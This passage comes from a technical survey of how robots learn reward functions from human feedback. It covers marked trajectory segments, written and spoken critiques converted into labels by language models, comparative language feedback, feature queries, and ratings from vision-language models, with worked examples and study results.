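Cui and Niekum also ran the grid test with noise levels of 10%, 20% and 40%, and found that lowering $\alpha$ helped at 40%. That range includes the 14% slip rate implied by Yu and colleagues' button-pressing clips. Real mistakes would probably cluster, though, because one misplaced cut mislabels several neighbouring steps. The method is also slow because it needs two rounds of sampling for every step of every candidate trajectory, and each sample requires solving the whole task again.

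### What "good" means

An algorithm can interpret "good" in at least three ways: the segment had a high return, the robot took the best action available, or the robot did better than usual. Suppose the arm has drifted too close to the pan and pulls back. The segment has a low return because the arm is still too close while it pulls back, but the person may well mark it as good because pulling back was the best thing to do. An algorithm that takes "good" to mean a high return would learn from this that the person likes the spoon near the pan, while Cui and Niekum's algorithm would learn that clearance matters.

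Their interpretation fails in a different way if the person is lenient. They set $\alpha$ to 200 for their error-free critic. At that setting, the formula gives an action worth just 0.05 less than the only alternative about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being called good. If a lenient person calls that action good even once, the robot could almost rule out the true reward function.

People do seem to mark generously, at least at first. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that a trainer's praise or blame for an action depends on how the learner has been behaving. A trainer can praise a clumsy move when the learner is a beginner and criticize the same move later. This fits the "better than usual" reading more closely than the other two, so early and late critiques may contradict each other even if the person's preferences never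 change.

A designer can reduce the ambiguity by defining the labels. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026), a set of models for labelling robot data, uses three labels for short steps of a run by a two-armed robot. "Failure" means that the step caused a major task failure, did something unsafe or made the task impossible to finish. "Suboptimal" means hesitant, inefficient, imprecise or wrong in a way the robot could recover from. Everything else is "normal". Annotators can use later events to identify an earlier mistake, but they still label it as a mistake if the robot recovers. By these rules, drifting towards the pan is suboptimal and pulling back is normal. In 40 test episodes, 81% of the labelled moments were normal, 13% suboptimal and 6% failures.

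### Turning a written critique into labels

Marking segments requires an interface for cutting up video, and many people would rather just say what went wrong. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, use a language model to turn such remarks into labels. In their main experiment, a simulated robot had to follow a hidden path through a grid of 5 by 10 cells, taking ten steps, each either right or up. The person could see the path and the robot couldn't. Pictures of household objects, such as a sofa or a clock, served as landmarks. Each round went as follows:

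1. The robot followed the path that its reward model currently rated highest.
2. The person looked at the robot's path and wrote a critique.
3. A program put the critique, the list of cells the robot had visited, and the names and positions of the landmarks into a prompt.
4. The language model, GPT-4o, decided what kind of remark it was and returned a list of cells, each labelled 1 (on the path) or 0 (off it).
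5. The labels updated the reward model, and the robot planned a new path.

The language model classifies the remark first because the same words can mean different things. "To the left of the lamp is good" could be praise for a step the robot took or advice about one it should take.

The reward model separately estimates the probability that each cell is on the path. Each estimate starts at 0.5, rises to 0.75 after one positive label, and falls to 0.25 after one negative label. When a person writes that steps 1 and 2 were right and that the robot should go above the clock, the estimates for three cells rise to 0.75. If the robot never visited the cell above the clock, neither a rating nor a marked segment could have identified that cell.

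### Spreading one sentiment score over everything

A simpler method scores a remark's sentiment, meaning how positive or negative it sounds, and applies that score to the whole trajectory. If six of the ten cells on a path are right and the person writes "terrible", all ten get the same low score. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues used this method as a baseline and credited it to *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020).

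The original method is more careful. Sumers and colleagues model a remark's sentiment $\zeta$ as

$$\zeta = \mathbf{f} \cdot \mathbf{w} + \text{noise}$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the person's weights and $\mathbf{f}$ lists the features the remark is about. Only general praise or criticism, such as "good job", applies to everything in the trajectory. "You should have gone to the living room" applies to the features of that action, and "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" applies to being in the kitchen.

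One study used a game in which a player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes and a teacher, who could see what each shape was worth, sent advice. Of the 1,040 rounds played by 104 pairs of people, 63% included general praise or criticism, 34% included descriptions of features and 6% included statements of what the player should have done. Teachers mostly described features early on and switched to praise as the players improved.

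Sumers and colleagues then paired new teachers with artificial learners. The best learner also assumed that people mention only what matters. It averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 44.3% for human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. In a separate test on remarks from the human pairs, this learner scored 58.2% when it learned only from descriptions of features and 50.4% when it learned only from general praise and criticism of the whole trajectory.

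General praise worked in that game because the same few colours and shapes appeared in every round. Pink squares, for example, were in many different collections, so the regression could estimate their value. In the grid, each cell has its own reward and a person gives only four remarks, so one misdirected score can easily go uncorrected. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also told people in the sentiment group to write overall verdicts such as "it is horrible", which left no detail for a better method to use.

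### Results from 26 people

Twenty-six people, most of them university students, gave 772 answers in 193 runs of four rounds each. Each person used two of the four kinds of human feedback in the table. The researchers also simulated a robot that received correct scores, either for the whole path or for each cell.

| Feedback | Runs | Exact path after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct total for the whole path | 50 | 0% |
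| Correct label for each visited cell | 50 | 25.0% |
| Choice between two paths | 56 | 0% |
| Overall verdict (sentiment) | 41 | 0% |
| Critique, no writing instructions | 45 | 0% |
| Critique, with writing instructions | 51 | 25.5% |

(A quarter of 50 runs would be 12.5, so one of those two figures must be slightly off.)

The first two rows isolate the effect of credit assignment, since both kinds of feedback were free of errors. After four rounds, the robot with a label for each cell strayed from the path less than half as often as the robot with a total. But the algorithm crudely gave every cell on the path an equal share of the total. A regression on all four totals could have recovered more information from them.

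The 0% for comparisons is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because almost any method limited to four comparisons would fail this test. Ten moves, each right or up, allow 1,024 sequences, and four comparisons can separate these into at most 16 groups. If every sequence were equally likely, an ideal learner given perfect answers would find the right one only 1.6% of the time. Leaving out sequences that run into a wall would raise this to about 4%, assuming a start in the corner.

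Average error is a fairer measure, and it was still lower for critiques with instructions than for comparisons (p = 0.0024). Critiques without instructions did not differ significantly from comparisons (p = 0.55). These tests treat every run as independent, but each person contributed several, so the true p-values are probably higher.

Label accuracy followed a similar pattern. With instructions, 70.6% of the language model's labels were correct, compared with 63.7% for comparisons. The comparison method made labels in an unusually crude way, applying the person's choice to every cell where the two paths differed, so mistakes in the better path counted as good.

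After one round, critiques with instructions reduced the error by 42%, more than correct labels for each cell did. Correct labels cover only the cells the robot has visited, while a person can send it to new cells. By the fourth round, correct labels had reduced the error more, but the difference was not significant.

### Remarks the language model couldn't use

Without instructions, people wrote remarks that another person would have understood easily. One person told the robot to follow the gray path until it reached the star, but the language model had no information about either, since finding them was the task. Another told it to go back to its first attempt, but the prompt contained only the latest one. Others gave directions such as "go up more on the right", which describe movements, while the reward model scores only cells.

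The researchers therefore gave one group a short list of rules. They told this group not to compare attempts, mention the path, start or star, or give directions of movement. They recommended referring to step numbers or furniture and saying which places were good or bad. People wrote about 17 words per remark with or without the rules. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that the rules increased label accuracy by 19.1%. If they mean percentage points, accuracy without the rules was only about 51.5%.

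The rules also made the remarks less ambiguous. The researchers gave the same remarks to five language models. At least three models agreed on 73.3% of the labels when people had followed the rules, and on 48.5% when they hadn't. Labels that all five models produced were correct 84% of the time, compared with 43% for labels that only one produced. A designer could use this agreement to discard doubtful labels without asking the person anything.

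Stronger language models helped only a little with the unguided remarks. For remarks given with instructions, the share of exact paths ranged from 9.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 31.4% for Sonar-reasoning. For unguided remarks, no model did better than 8.8%. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and the test replayed remarks about paths that a robot using GPT-4o had taken. But even a newer model can't look up a path that is missing from its prompt. The designer can fix some of these failures by including earlier attempts in the prompt, and others by letting the reward model score movements as well as places.

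The gray path is partly an artefact of the experiment, since a person at home has no such line to refer to. But they will still know things the robot doesn't, and might say "not while it's hot" about a pan whose temperature the robot can't sense.

### The two-joint arm and the Rubik's cube

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tested the method on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. The critic watched a video with frame numbers and coloured circles as landmarks, and could write, for example, that the movement from frame 4 to frame 8 was wrong. The language model then labelled the matching arm positions, and a neural network learned a reward from them.

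Ten remarks raised the average reward by 40%. After ten comparisons, the arm at first kept repeating a trajectory in which it stayed fully bent. Neither method did as well as training on the true reward. The researchers hid the target's location from the language model, but the reward network's input still included the distance to the target. The network therefore only had to learn that short distances are good, which is much easier than working out where the target is. One of the researchers wrote all the remarks, for three target positions.

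In the Rubik's cube test, the robot had to make an orange X on the front face. It succeeded after ten remarks, while ten comparisons produced no meaningful improvement. A robot trained on a hand-written reward for each correct square got stuck with three of the five squares right. For a second pattern, the Italian flag, five remarks produced nearly twice the reward of five comparisons, but the robot stopped at 6.67 out of a possible 7.88.

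However, the cube test provides little evidence about critiques. A researcher again wrote the remarks, and all ten for the orange X stated the goal outright, so the language model could have labelled the finished pattern as good after the first one. A person can't state a goal through a comparison. The result shows that telling a robot the goal is faster than making it guess, but stating a goal doesn't require anyone to judge which parts of an attempt were good.

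### From simulations to physical robots

The grid makes critiques unusually easy for the language model to interpret, because every state has a short name, such as b3, and the list of visited cells describes the trajectory completely. With a real robot arm, the model would have to find "the bit where it nearly tipped over" in video, and errors in finding that moment would add to errors in understanding the sentence. The researchers also had to write a new prompt for each environment. Their results are good evidence that learning is faster from labels for individual states than from a single judgment of the whole trajectory, and that people need guidance in writing critiques, but weak evidence that the method would work on a physical robot.

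Studies with more realistic tasks have had similar problems with language. In *QuickLAP* (2025), people corrected a robot in a driving task by speaking and steering. Non-experts said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any of the robot's features, and one told the robot to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) had people type corrections for a seven-joint arm, but showed them a simulated arm because some of the methods it compared made the real arm move erratically.

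The stronger evidence from physical robots comes from marked events rather than free-form comments. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) started from about 100,000 recordings of real robots and marked where the robot stalled, lost progress or recovered. People and a language model marked the recordings separately, and a third party settled disagreements. On one set of 8,146 trajectories, people and the model chose the same main category 88% of the time.

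These annotators didn't have to decide whether a moment was good in any absolute sense. They only had to say that it was worse than an earlier moment in the same run. If a cup slips and the robot picks it up again, the predicted progress $p_t$ during the slip should be lower than both the value before it, $p_a$, and the value after the recovery, $p_r$. The loss is

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\big)^2$$

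where $m$ is a margin. With $p_a = 0.60$, $p_r = 0.65$ and $m = 0.10$, training pushes the prediction for the slip down until it reaches 0.50. Successful runs without such events set the overall scale, with progress rising steadily from 0 to 1. The robot then gets extra reward when predicted progress goes up and loses reward when it goes down.

Nie and colleagues trained Franka arms for 30 minutes on each of six tasks. These are the average success rates:

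| Reward | Three insertion tasks | Three other manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Marked events | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Robometer is a reward model that learns partly from comparisons of whole trajectories. It differs from the new method in other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled test on four simulated tasks, using the same network for both. Marked events again led to better policies than whole-trajectory comparisons. But like the progress scores that Yu, Fang and colleagues collected, the marks don't measure how the robot does a task.

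*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses segments to choose training data instead of learning a reward. A model cuts the robots' own runs into stretches of progress, idling, failure and recovery, and the policy learns from the useful ones. The full system reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four physical tasks. Adding the useful stretches to people's recovery demonstrations raised the success rate 1.5 to 3 times as much as using the demonstrations alone. Some of that extra gain may come from having more data rather than from cutting it in the right places.

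Finer-grained feedback doesn't always help. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave AI agents feedback on a robot's failures so that they could revise its policy. In one task, the failure started with an earlier mistake that motion-level feedback couldn't reveal, because such feedback left out steps such as perception. Feedback on each meaningful step, such as locating an object, raised success to 90%. In a syringe-packing task, the mistake was obvious from the final scene, and feedback on the whole attempt was enough to reach 90%. Similarly, a person who marks the moment a robot drops something may miss the poor grasp that caused it.

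*Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) found that finer labels could make a policy worse. It trained a policy on quality labels and then asked it for the best quality. With one label per trajectory, the robot succeeded 84.3% of the time on a simulated task called Square. The success rate was 48.0% with a label for each step, based on the eight steps on either side, and 71.0% with both kinds of label. The labels came from an automatic score, so this isn't a test of human critics. But a score for a short window can't account for what the movement leads to later, and neither could a person who saw only that clip.

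## Critiques that say what should change

A mark on the bad part of a trajectory shows the robot where it went wrong, but not what to do instead. Comparative language feedback, such as "move farther from the pan", tells it what to change. Yang and colleagues were the first to learn a reward function from this kind of feedback alone. Such a remark compares the trajectory the person saw with a better one that nobody has seen, so the robot has to infer what the better trajectory would be like and what the choice of remark reveals about the person's reward function.

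### Sentences and trajectories in one space

Before it meets any user, the robot learns from examples what such sentences mean. Each example contains two trajectories and a sentence describing a difference between them. The sentence doesn't have to express a preference. D is faster than A, so "move faster" correctly describes the change from A to D, even for someone who dislikes fast robots.

One neural network turns each trajectory into a vector $\phi$, and a small language model called T5 turns the sentence into a vector $\psi$ of the same length. Training makes the sentence vector point the same way as the step from the first trajectory to the second, by minimising the alignment loss

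$$L_{\text{align}} = -\log \sigma\big(\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose the vectors contained just clearance and speed, so that A was (0.2, 0.8) and D was (0.9, 0.9). If the vector for "move farther from the pan" is (1, 0), its dot product with the step from A to D is 0.7 and the loss is 0.40. If the language model had the sentence backwards, as (−1, 0), the loss would be 1.10. The real vectors are much longer, and the networks decide for themselves what the entries represent.

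Another term in the loss keeps the length of trajectory vectors at or below about 1 and the length of sentence vectors close to 1. This stops the vectors from growing without limit, but it also gives "a little farther" and "much farther" vectors of about the same length, so the length can't show how big a change the person wants.

Yang and colleagues tested this on two simulated arms, one lifting a cube and one pressing a button. They measured features such as height and speed in a few hundred recorded trajectories, wrote short sentences about each feature, and used GPT-3.5 to expand these to more than 600 sentences per task. On new trajectories and sentences, the sentence vector pointed the right way 84.9% of the time for the cube and 82.9% for the button. Without extra training for T5, the figures were 76.3% and 73.4%. Guessing would score 50%, because the test only checks whether the sentence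 vector points forwards or backwards. The test doesn't measure how often the networks confuse a remark about height with one about speed.

### Two lessons from one remark

When a user comments on a trajectory, the algorithm adds the sentence vector to the trajectory vector. The sum, $\phi + \psi$, stands for an improved trajectory, which doesn't have to exist. In the two-number example, "move farther from the pan" takes A from (0.2, 0.8) to (1.2, 0.8), although clearance can't go above 1. The reward model can still score the imagined trajectory because it works on vectors.

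Each remark then trains the reward model through two Bradley–Terry comparisons. In the explicit part of the loss, the improved trajectory should beat the original. In the implicit part, it should also beat the trajectories that other remarks would have led to, because the person could have said any of those things and didn't. For $n$ remarks, with $k$ alternatives $\tilde\psi$ drawn at random from a stored set of sentences, the loss is

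$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big[\log P(\phi_i + \psi_i \succ \phi_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\log P(\phi_i + \psi_i \succ \phi_i + \tilde\psi_{ij})\Big]$$

For the remark about A, with "move faster", or (0, 1), as the only alternative, the two parts come to:

| Part of the loss | Comparison | Clearance 3, speed 1 | Clearance 1, speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Farther" beats no change | 0.05 | 0.31 |
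| Implicit | "Farther" beats "faster" | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Both sets of weights reward extra clearance, so the explicit part hardly distinguishes them. Nearly all the evidence that clearance matters more than speed comes from the implicit part, so that part's assumption about people is important.

### What people choose to mention

The assumption is that people mention the change that would help most. Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024), in a workshop paper called *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, had already noted the need for a model of how people pick the feature they comment on. The simulated people in Yang and colleagues' experiments use a softmax over the gaps between the trajectory they see and the best one, multiplied by the weights:

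$$P(\text{mention } i) = \frac{e^{w_i (f_i^* - f_i)}}{\sum_j e^{w_j (f_j^* - f_j)}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ in the trajectory and $f_i^*$ is its value in the best one. If D is the best trajectory, a person watching A sees a gap of 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 for clearance and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for speed, and mentions the pan with probability 0.88.

The implicit part of the loss leaves these gaps out. If the reward is a weighted sum, the trajectory that the person watched cancels:

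$$w \cdot (\phi + \psi) - w \cdot (\phi + \tilde\psi) = w \cdot (\psi - \tilde\psi)$$

With the true weights, the implicit part therefore gives "farther" a probability of 0.88 against "faster", whatever the robot has just done. This probability matches the speaker model for A only by coincidence. C already has as much clearance as D, so its gaps are 0 and 0.6. The person then mentions the pan with probability 0.35. They would usually say "move faster", and the robot would take this as evidence that speed matters more than clearance.

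A neural reward model could in principle learn that extra clearance stops being useful beyond some point. But it would have to learn this from imagined trajectories, many of which lie well outside the range of real ones. The errors may also partly cancel if the robot shows a wide mix of trajectories, since people then comment most often on the features with large weights. The danger grows as the robot improves, because once it reliably avoids the pan, the person has only smaller complaints left.

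Some people may choose what to mention by how easy it is to put into words, rather than by potential benefit. It is easier to say "faster" than to describe how the spoon should tilt. If ease of wording adds 2 to the score for speed in the softmax, a person watching A mentions speed half the time, even though clearance accounts for 2.1 of the 2.2 points of return that A is missing. The explicit part still correctly learns that the person wants more speed, but the implicit part wrongly learns that speed would add as much return as clearance.

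Other people may always mention whatever looks most dangerous. They would bring up the pan after almost every trajectory and never mention speed. The robot would correctly learn that clearance matters more than speed, but it couldn't tell whether it matters three times as much or thirty. It might then take needlessly long detours, even if the person stops caring about clearance once the spoon is a safe distance from the pan.

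Research on language outside robotics gives the implicit part mixed support. Sumers and colleagues used a cruder version, in which every remark also lowered the weights of all the features it left out. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) compared a literal reading of 2,772 remarks from an experiment with a reading that also drew conclusions from the speaker's choice of words. The richer reading raised the average reward by 0.42 for the 1,203 instructions but slightly lowered it for descriptions of features. Participants' descriptions were almost always true, and the richer reading didn't always preserve their literal meaning. "Move farther from the pan" is worded like an instruction, but its lasting content describes what is good, so it isn't clear which result applies.

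How useful a critique is also depends on how far ahead the speaker is thinking. In simulations, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) found that speakers who consider only the present situation talk about what is visible in it, and that their remarks generalise poorly. A person commenting on one clip after another could easily do the same.

### Results in simulation and with ten people

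In both simulated tasks, the reward model approached the true preferences faster with remarks than with comparisons, and both parts of the loss together worked better than either alone. However, the simulated people chose their remarks by the softmax rule, so the second result doesn't show that the implicit part suits real people.

The robot can also use remarks without learning a reward. It searches a fixed set of trajectories for the one whose difference from the current trajectory best matches the remark, shows it, and asks for another remark. Over 15 rounds, the trajectories improved in both tasks but never matched the best available ones. Each step ignores earlier remarks, so the robot can undo an earlier improvement. For example, "farther from the pan" might lead to a slow trajectory, and "faster" might then lead back to one near the pan. A reward model avoids this because it learns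 from every remark so far.

Yang and colleagues then had ten people teach a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan on a stove. The researchers had trained the shared space on recordings from this kitchen. Each participant used two methods, typing a remark about one trajectory or choosing between two, and answered 20 queries about random trajectories with each. After every five queries, participants rated the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest. Half the participants started with each method.

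The language method scored higher on every attribute in the questionnaire, by 23.9% on average. Ratings of the chosen trajectories were also significantly higher over the whole session (p < 0.05). A query took 11.3% less time with language, including the typing. People watched half as many clips with language, so thinking and typing must have used up much of the time this saved. Query time also varied more from person to person with language. Nine of the ten people were satisfied with the time efficiency of language, against one for comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, and only six found language convenient.

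With language, the average rating fell between the fifth and the tenth query, and this drop is still unexplained. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rating after five queries may have been too high by chance, or that people are more lenient when they have watched only five clips, but they didn't test either idea. The reward model may also have actually got worse for a while, for instance by misreading remarks in the way described above.

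The setting also favoured language. The instructions asked people to have the robot pick up the spoon and avoid the pan, and invited them to adjust its speed, and the sentences in the training data were based on the same three features. Someone who cared about how level the spoon stayed would have been a much harder test of the method, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is limited to objects that appeared in training. The robot could also choose from only 32 recorded trajectories. In a separate study of improvement without a reward model, some people were satisfied quickly, while others needed many rounds, perhaps because none of the 32 matched what they wanted.

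### Choosing which trajectory to show

In the 2024 experiments, the robot picked trajectories at random. Hirota and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, have it pick the trajectory for which the person's remark should reveal the most about their weights. They use the same measure of expected information as for choosing comparisons, but the robot must predict remarks instead of choices.

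The earlier example with two candidate weightings shows why the choice matters. The robot thinks (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally likely for clearance and speed, and D is the best trajectory under both. This table uses the softmax speaker model and adds a trajectory G, which is both slow and close to the pan:

| Trajectory shown | Clearance, speed | Chance of a remark about the pan under (3, 1) | Same chance under (1, 3) | Information |
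|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.08 bits |
| C | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.04 bits |
| F | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.11 bits |
| G | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 bits |

The robot learns most from asking about G, which has two equally large faults for the person to choose between. It learns less from A, even though the person's answer is very predictable under the true weights, because A passes so close to the pan that even someone who cares three times as much about speed would probably mention the pan.

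In Hirota and colleagues' speaker model, a remark is more likely when its vector aligns more closely with the step from the displayed trajectory to the person's ideal one. To find that ideal, they assume that the reward is linear in the trajectory's vector and that the weight vector and the trajectory vectors all have a length of about 1. The best trajectory then has the same vector as the weights, since the dot product of two such vectors is largest when they are equal. These assumptions build in a trade-off. In the two-number example, a person with weights of 3 and 1 would have an ideal with three times as much clearance as speed, which rules out a trajectory like D that is good at both. The learned vectors may be arranged differently, so it is hard to know how much this matters in practice.

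The robot uses the linear model only to choose its questions, then trains a neural reward model on the answers. In simulation, this method learned faster than asking about random trajectories, which in turn did better than comparisons. It also predicted preferences slightly better than two other ways of choosing questions. A version that kept the linear model as its final reward did worse, and its results fluctuated from one query to the next.

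The simulations also showed that as the comparison method received more answers, it predicted the person's choices better, but the trajectory it ranked highest got worse. A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still be wrong about which trajectory is best, and the robot uses the top-ranked trajectory as its plan.

In a third study, again with ten people and the real arm, choosing the questions instead of asking random ones raised subjective scores by 8.31% on average. That is about a third of the gap between language and comparisons in the earlier study. With so few people, the estimate is rough.

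### Asking which feature made the difference

A robot can also ask for the reason behind a comparison. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had people choose between two trajectories and then name the feature most responsible for their choice. The researchers call the second question a feature query. If every feature is scored so that more is better, the chance of naming feature $i$ is

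$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta w_i |f_i(A) - f_i(C)|}}{\sum_j e^{\beta w_j |f_j(A) - f_j(C)|}}$$

For A and C with β = 1, clearance contributes 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 and speed contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the person names clearance with probability 0.83. This model looks much like the speaker model for remarks, but the robot has both trajectories and doesn't have to infer the person's ideal. It can therefore detect when someone names speed only because the two trajectories hardly differ in clearance.

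Basu and colleagues tested the idea on driving style, with seven features such as speed and distance to other cars. In a small pilot study, people chose between trajectories much more consistently when they also had to give a reason, with a rationality coefficient of 5.65 instead of 1.6. For two trajectories whose returns differ by 0.5, the higher coefficient raises the chance of picking the better one from 0.69 to 0.94. Participants thought giving reasons had helped them compare. But the algorithm also picked easier pairs, which differed in only a few features, when participants had to give reasons, so the improvement may have little to do with the reasons.

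In the main study, ten students answered 20 queries with reasons and 20 without. They then watched pairs of trajectories in ten new situations, one from each learned reward, and 74% of the time chose the trajectory from the reward learned with reasons. The study equalized the number of queries but not the time spent answering them, and a query with a reason contains two questions, so some of this advantage came from the students' extra work.

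Letting people answer "I don't know" to the feature question also helped in simulation. In one test, the robot's final belief in the true weights rose from 0.012 to 0.016. But when the robot also accounted for likely skips when choosing questions, the figure fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues had expected a better model of the user to improve learning, and suspect that the model interacts badly with their rule for choosing questions.

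Feature queries work only if the robot has a list of features that people understand. A user who dislikes how the car brakes can't say so if braking isn't on the list.

### Adding, broadening and removing features

FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses remarks to change the list itself. After each remark, a language model goes through three operations:

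1. Add: if the current features can't explain the remark, the model names a new feature and writes the code to measure it.
2. Generalise: the model works out the purpose of the remark and broadens features to match, for example from distance to a laptop to distance to any electronic device.
3. Mask: the model checks each feature and removes those that don't matter for the task.

FLEX uses the remarks only to determine which features count, and it learns the weights from demonstrations. It therefore doesn't use the part of a remark about how much a feature matters, such as "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop". Yang and colleagues' method learns how much features matter, but it can't add a feature that its training data lacked.

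One test sequence shows why a robot might need all three operations. An arm is carrying a full cup of coffee. The user tells it to go near a bowl, and the robot adds the bowl as a feature. A laptop appears, the user says "don't spill on my laptop", and the robot adds a second feature. When the bowl later overlaps with the laptop, the robot is drawn towards the bowl and away from the laptop until the user tells it to ignore the bowl. Next, a phone appears beside the laptop. The robot avoids both, which satisfies the user, but it is responding only to the laptop. A user who judges only the behaviour has no reason to correct this mistake until someone takes the laptop away. The user then says "don't spill on my phone too", and the robot starts to avoid electronics in general.

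In a simple grid world, the researchers compared FLEX with three other methods on seven problems, one for each combination of operations. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour:

| Method | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Adding features only | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Listing many features, then masking | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting the whole list in one prompt | 0.64 | 0.99 |

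The two methods with only one operation were bound to fail on some of these problems. The single prompt is a fairer comparison because it could make any change, but it was unreliable. All the methods used GPT-4o, so a current model might do better with one prompt.

When the researchers ran each operation separately on 105 trials, adding went wrong 8.6% of the time, generalising 5.7% and masking 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one remark in six would cause at least one wrong edit.

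Twelve people then typed five corrections in a row for each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher on task performance, understanding of their intent, and leaving other behaviour alone than they rated the method that only adds features. Against the masking method, only the difference in understanding was significant. FLEX wasn't significantly easier to use than either method.

The researchers chose the preferences that these participants taught, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Such preferences suit FLEX because it relies on the language model's common sense to guess the intent behind a remark. The researchers say that this reliance fails for personal or unusual preferences. Someone who wants coffee kept away from one particular laptop, but doesn't mind it near the phone beside it, would have to correct the robot's assumption that the preference covers all electronics.

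### Correcting the motion or the reward

Many systems that take spoken corrections never learn a reward. When a pan is on the robot's right, "move left" and "move farther from the pan" have the same effect on an arm carrying a spoon. In a kitchen with the pan on the left, a robot that had memorised "move left" would carry the spoon over the pan, whereas one that had learned a reward with a larger weight on clearance would still keep the spoon away.

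In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) studied pure motion corrections. Their robots use a vision-language-action policy, a large model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. After a failure, a person writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts it into a direction, a size and a time window. On later attempts, the robot adds that push to its normal movements without changing the policy.

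This method can fix only errors in how far or how hard the robot moves, which accounted for less than a quarter of the failing instructions for each of the two policies the researchers examined. More often, the robot had misunderstood the instruction or picked the wrong object. Where the method applied, it could work very well. After the researchers moved the base of a real arm, one sentence per failing run raised success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30, in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at zero. The researchers wrote all the sentences themselves.

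A fixed push can also cause failures. When Kwon and colleagues replayed one correction on 50 simulated attempts to put a mug in a microwave, 5 of the 9 attempts that had failed now succeeded, but 8 of the 41 that had succeeded now failed. The robot had no information about the purpose of the push, so it couldn't determine when to leave it out.

Corrections can have a lasting effect without a reward. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides the robot's policy in two. A high-level policy uses camera images to choose short verbal commands, which a low-level policy carries out. A person's spoken correction temporarily replaces the high-level command. The system stores the correction with the camera images from that moment, and later trains the high-level policy to give the same command in similar scenes.

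Shi and colleagues tried this on a two-armed robot that packed bags, prepared trail mix and cleaned plates, with 20 trials per evaluation. Live corrections raised success rates at the various stages by 15 to 50 percentage points. After training on the stored remarks, the robot kept gains of 15 to 45 points without live corrections. For example, it had learned to generate the instruction to open the gripper wider before trying again. The people giving corrections had no background in robotics research or computer science.

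For a clumsy robot, a critique that says what should change may be more useful than a reward, because the robot is already pursuing the user's goal and only needs guidance on what to try next. But the low-level policy must already be able to carry out the suggested change. The robot also learns what to do, but not why, in scenes like those it has seen, so it has no way to weigh speed against safety in a new plan.

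The two kinds of correction overlap, because a remark about motion is also evidence about the reward. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) models a speaker whose words reveal the speaker's preferences both directly and through the action they suggest. For example, "move left" suggests an action, and a listener who sees the pan on the right can guess the reason.

*QuickLAP* makes a similar inference from a remark and a physical correction given together, and stores the result as reward weights. One language model identifies which features the remark is about, and another estimates how much each weight should change and with what confidence. "Stay away from the cones" produces a large change in one weight, while a vague "Stay away!" produces a smaller change and gives the physical correction more influence. In simulation, leaving the physical correction out of the update made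 little difference, because the simulated users named the features directly. When 15 non-experts steered a simulated car, their remarks were often indirect, and using both the remark and the correction made the learned weights significantly more accurate.

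## Ratings and critiques given by vision-language models

A person's time limits how much feedback a robot can get. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) allows up to 10,000 ratings for teaching a simulated arm one task. White and colleagues' participants gave about 14 ratings a minute, and at that pace a person would need almost 12 hours. Luu and colleagues instead got the ratings from a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in text or scores.

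In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robots. They found that a high score tends to show less about the task when the method needs fewer resources and gives verdicts earlier and more often. They regard a person's verdict as the label closest to the intended task, and describe how such verdicts become training data for judges that need fewer resources.

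### What remains of the person's judgment

A vision-language model gets information about what people want only from the task description, the rubric that defines each rating, and its training data, so it does not have the weights that a particular person puts on clearance and speed.

Suppose the task description is "carry the spoon to the table". Trajectory A passes very close to the pan but still delivers the spoon, so a model could reasonably give it the same rating as D. The designer can add "keep well away from the pan", but only if they already know this preference, and the rating would still depend on how the model interprets "well away".

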